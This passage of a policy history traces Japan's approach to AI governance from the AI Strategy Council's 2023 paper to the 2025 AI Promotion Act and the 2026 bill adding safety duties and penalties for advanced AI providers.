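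Japanese companies and schools have been slow to adopt AI, even though the council supposed that the public is fond of robots. According to the party's white paper, the share of Japanese companies that plan to use generative AI actively is about half that in the United States, Europe and China. Fewer than one in ten companies with under 100 employees use AI at all. Japan came 54th of 55 countries in an OECD comparison of AI use in schools.

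Japanese models were also behind, and the party acknowledged a large gap with leading countries in AI investment and skilled people. The 2026 budget includes 387.3 billion yen for developing models that can work with several kinds of data and eventually control robots, more than five times the maximum value of the 2024 cloud subsidies. By 2027, the party wants the project to produce a system for AI agents that matches the world's top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of performance.

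The party no longer wanted Japan to make everything itself, which it considered unrealistic. It proposed domestic control in areas where a failure or a foreign decision could do the most harm, such as defence and essential infrastructure, and using the best available technology in other areas.

Sakura's own service shows how such a mixture can work. In October 2026 the company announced in *【さくらのAI Engine】「Kimi-K2.6」提供終了* that it would stop offering one Chinese model, Kimi-K2.6, and planned to introduce two others, from DeepSeek and the GLM series. A customer who runs an open model on servers in Japan pays a Japanese company and is less affected if a foreign supplier withdraws. But the customer still depends on developers abroad for new versions and learns little about how they trained the model.

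## How it was received and what the government did next, 2023 to 2026

The ministers who attended on 26 May 2023 welcomed the draft but stressed different parts of it. Taro Kono, the digital minister, warned that if Japan looked only at the risks and became too timid, it would close off AI's potential. He wanted officials to assess the benefits as accurately as the dangers. Sanae Takaichi, who was responsible for economic security and science, worried about leaks of sensitive technology and harm to democracy. But according to the council's minutes, she argued that policy had to start from the fact that people keep using a technology once it is released.

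### Press coverage

Some of the coverage did not mention the paper. Komiya's Reuters report that day was about the coming G7 talks. A month later, JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a translated article from a Japanese science newspaper, described only the meeting of 11 May.

An English-language news report on the draft is a poor guide to the final text. The reporter wrote that the draft raised concerns about a lack of regulation, and that Japanese experts were urging caution over the use of illegally obtained information to train AI. In the final text, the council warned against excessive regulation and did not mention illegally obtained data. The closest it came was to raise the question of when training on copyrighted works unreasonably harms the copyright owners. The members revised the draft that evening, so the reporter may have seen different wording.

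### What publishers, artists and companies wanted

Published criticism of the paper itself is scarce. Most commentary from these weeks is about AI policy in general, and the most detailed complaint was published nine days before the paper.

In its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI*, dated 17 May 2023, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association objected to Article 30-4, the copyright exception for data analysis. It pointed out that rights holders in the European Union can opt out of commercial use, while Japan's exception covers commercial use and has no opt-out. It also argued that parliament had passed the exception in 2018 without much debate because the government presented it as help for Japanese search engines and hardly mentioned AI, so publishers had seen no threat in it.

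The association also had a commercial interest. Newspapers sell access to their archives and had begun selling article data to AI developers. That market would shrink if developers could copy the same articles from news websites for free, and the publishers thought such copying might fall outside the exception. They wanted rules requiring developers to disclose which news organisations' content they had used, and government action before unlicensed use became established practice.

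The council relied on voluntary openness and further study, and did not go that far. The 26 May paper acknowledged the problem for publishers but offered no remedy.

Artists' concerns appear second-hand in the council's records. At a June 2023 meeting, one member said that many creators protested against AI without distinguishing between training a system and using its output, and that some people attacked artists who worked with AI. Another member described AI users who boasted of their earnings and taunted the artists whose work they had imitated. The second member wanted respect for original creators, but also feared that people would abandon the technology if others were too quick to call its use illegal.

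Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, took a position much closer to the council's. Its *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs*, published on 9 June 2023, called for guardrails, wider use of AI and a stronger domestic capacity to develop it. The paper cited the Tentative Summary twice in footnotes, without criticising it. Keidanren went further than the council by calling for a comprehensive national strategy and a "command center" within the government. It also asked for clarity about the responsibilities of developers, providers and users, which the council had not addressed. On copyright, it asked the government to consider what rules and legal system would suit Japan, including soft law.

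### Guidance under existing law

Within four days, the communications ministry gave the other G7 governments a summary of the paper as a basis for discussion in the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan then sent them a questionnaire on their views of generative AI.

At home, the paper's three themes of risk, use and development soon reappeared in the draft of the Integrated Innovation Strategy for 2023, fulfilling Takaichi's promise to carry the paper into policy documents. According to The Japan News' *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023), published on 1 June, the government planned to promote generative AI and strengthen domestic development while dealing with risks such as copyright infringement and leaks of secrets. The draft's wording on new rules committed the government to very little, since the government promised only to examine the risks in light of international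 discussions and study necessary measures.

In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission issued more specific guidance than the Tentative Summary had given. It told businesses and public bodies what to watch for when using generative AI services and reminded them to follow the privacy law. The Tentative Summary had cited no statute for privacy risks.

On 26 June Kazuo Yana, the deputy education minister, told the council that his ministry planned to publish provisional guidelines for schools early in July. Pupils would first have to understand what generative AI is like, and schools would then decide whether a given use served the purpose of the lesson. Some schools would pilot its use, and all would teach pupils to check facts. Teachers were to make clear that entering AI output in a competition as original work might be improper. A council member thought the draft overlooked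 bullying, since a pupil could use an image generator to humiliate a classmate.

The AI Strategy Council had asked the government to begin on copyright by explaining the current law. The Agency for Cultural Affairs held an online seminar on 19 June 2023, which about 9,000 people watched. In March 2024 a subcommittee of the agency's advisory council responded to the request that officials and experts sort out the copyright questions. It published an interpretation of how the law applies to AI training and AI-generated content, but the statute did not change.

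The Tentative Summary did not settle the dispute over AI and copying. According to the council's minutes (2024), one member said two months later that artists were still very anxious. Another complained that some people believed copying was acceptable if an AI system did it, and asked for a public campaign to correct them.

The council had also suggested revising the older guidelines for companies. Takaichi went further in June 2023 and asked the communications and industry ministries to merge theirs, so that developers, providers and users could consult a single text. The ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, after the council had approved them in writing. The guidelines ask companies to respect the rule of law, human rights and democracy when they develop, provide or use AI. The Japan Times reported that the guidelines left companies to take the necessary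 measures themselves.

In February 2024 the government had also set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to study how to test AI systems for safety. This gave Japan a body that could work on the audit standard missing from the 2023 paper.

### The turn to legislation

A year after the Tentative Summary, the government began to consider binding rules. *Japanese government drafts basic AI regulation policies* (The Japan News, 20 May 2024) reported that officials would consider legally requiring major developers to disclose certain information. In 2023 the council had only wanted to ask for such disclosure.

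The council discussed the new policy on 22 May. The Japan Times reported that the rules would mainly cover developers of generative AI and aim to prevent systems that could lead to human rights violations, weapons production, crime or terrorism. Lower-risk developers, providers and users would remain under the guidelines. The council would also discuss whether industry-specific rules could cover AI in medical equipment and self-driving cars.

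The members who commented on the policy supported it. One of them expected criticism, but thought much of it would come from people using "high risk" to mean different things. That member also wanted the government to recruit more specialists, because officials who depend on companies for technical knowledge may end up writing the rules those companies prefer.

The timing suggests that foreign law mattered. The European Union had given final approval to its AI Act the day before the meeting, and since October 2023 an American executive order had required some developers to report safety tests. Japanese public opinion also favoured rules. In a survey the government's advisers cited later that year, 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and 13% thought they could use AI safely under current rules and laws.

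The council set up the AI Institutional Study Group, which interviewed companies, experts and local governments. The group's conclusions were milder than the policy of May 2024. In the *Interim Report (Tentative)*, a joint draft with the council from late 2024, the group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but said lawmakers must define exactly what a penalty covers, which takes time in a field that changes quickly. The group also thought Japanese companies were so conscientious about compliance that a new law might lead them to drop harmless research.

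The group therefore wanted the law to regulate only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. This is a stricter test than the council's in 2023, which was whether existing law could handle a problem. Now a gap in the law does not justify a new rule if companies are likely to deal with the problem themselves. The argument depends on companies cooperating, and the evidence about conscientious Japanese firms has little bearing on the foreign firms that supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

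The group finished its report in early 2025. It recognized that the government could not find out what companies were doing without the companies' help. It recommended a law that would let the government ask domestic and foreign companies for information, and a central body to direct AI policy.

### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Cabinet Office's stated reasons for the law are that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many of its people were uneasy about the risks.

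The Act places most of its duties on the state. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI in their work must cooperate with national and local policy. Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI and analyses cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights and interests. It then gives companies guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures". The Act contains no penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

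In the cloned-voice fraud, the caller is still prosecuted under the Penal Code, as in 2023. The Act now also lets the government examine the company that supplied the voice software and advise it to add safeguards, but it sets no penalty for ignoring that advice.

The Act thus kept most of the 2023 procedure, which relies first on self-governance and existing statutes. It also clarified some of what the council had left vague by putting a permanent body in charge and giving the government's inquiries a legal basis. A supplementary article requires the government to review the Act as circumstances change.

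The expert panel that the eight council members joined now advises the headquarters, much as the council once advised ministers. In October 2026 officials showed the panel examples of what AI should do for public services, industry, daily life and crisis management by 2030. They also presented figures on how far Japan was from those goals, including that only 8.9% of the health and care sector used generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

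In an October 2025 editorial, the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, argued that the government was playing down the risks of AI. The government argued that Japan had fallen behind, that existing laws already covered much of the harm, and that heavy rules would discourage already cautious companies. A Cabinet Office official's 2025 list of AI risks, presented as personal views, did include loss of human control, a larger danger that the council's list had omitted.

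### Plans and codes

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and began revising it about six months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the early revision to the speed of technical progress. The drafters worried about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and they wanted closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers. They also promised support for technology that detects AI-generated content, which the council had requested three years earlier.

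For intellectual property and transparency, the government chose a "comply or explain" code, under which a company either follows the principles or gives its reasons for not doing so. The code partly meets the request newspaper publishers made in 2023 for mandatory disclosure, but a company can satisfy it by explaining why it will not disclose.

### Penalties

By autumn 2026 the government had decided that advice was not enough for the most powerful systems. It set up a seven-member working group under the expert panel to review the AI Promotion Act, chaired by Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor. The members included Okada, the lawyer from the original council. On 9 November Takaichi, by then prime minister, told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the act and related rules.

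At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, members disagreed about how much to change. One said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another asked whether the government could use the article to demand reports when harm was only likely, since it refers to harm that has already happened. Others warned against treating every problem as a matter for AI law. They also feared that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, domestic companies would carry most of the burden.

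In an outline of 18 November, the working group recorded that some companies had refused to cooperate with the government's surveys under Article 16, though it did not name the companies or the surveys. Because the 2025 law had relied on cooperation, these refusals strengthened the case for compulsion and mattered more than a general argument for or against regulation.

The group also heard from six AI companies on 11 November. 日本時事新聞 reported the positions of several of them:

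- Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were insufficient. It supported clear rules for the developers of the most advanced models, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months.
- Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a system's release, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan.
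- SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted reporting kept to what was necessary, and wanted the same rules to reach services run from abroad.

In its outline, the group kept existing laws and guidelines as the normal response and rejected a general law covering all AI risks. It proposed new duties only for providers of high-performance AI, and only for dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not have the same duties. The law would cover foreign services if enough people in Japan used them.

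If criminals used a powerful model to shut down hospital computers, the 2025 Act would let the government ask the model's provider what happened, but the provider could refuse to answer. The outline would require the provider to take safety measures and to report the attack. The government could recommend further measures and then order them. The provider would face a penalty if it withheld the report or disobeyed the order, but not simply because its safeguards had failed.

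This "indirect" penalty, as the group called it, lets companies choose their own safeguards until the government intervenes. The drawback is that a careless provider may go unpunished for the first disaster if it reports the disaster and obeys afterwards.

On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill. According to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would let the government punish businesses that disobey its orders. Jiji thought the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo report, relayed by the Chinese site IT之家, cited AI escaping control as one of the threats behind the bill.

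The size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. The working group's outline from nine days earlier contained no figures. If Faisal is right, the largest fine would be below the $1 million maximum under American state laws such as California's, and far below the European Union's maximum of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

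The working group also had not settled which systems are powerful enough to count. European and Californian law base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. One member objected that developers will need less and less computation to build equally capable models, so Japan should also measure what a model can do.

At the start of December 2026, the bill had not yet gone to parliament, and the Act of 2025 remained in force without penalties. Meanwhile, the government's regulatory reform council had begun work on removing regulatory obstacles to AI and self-driving vehicles and planned to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.
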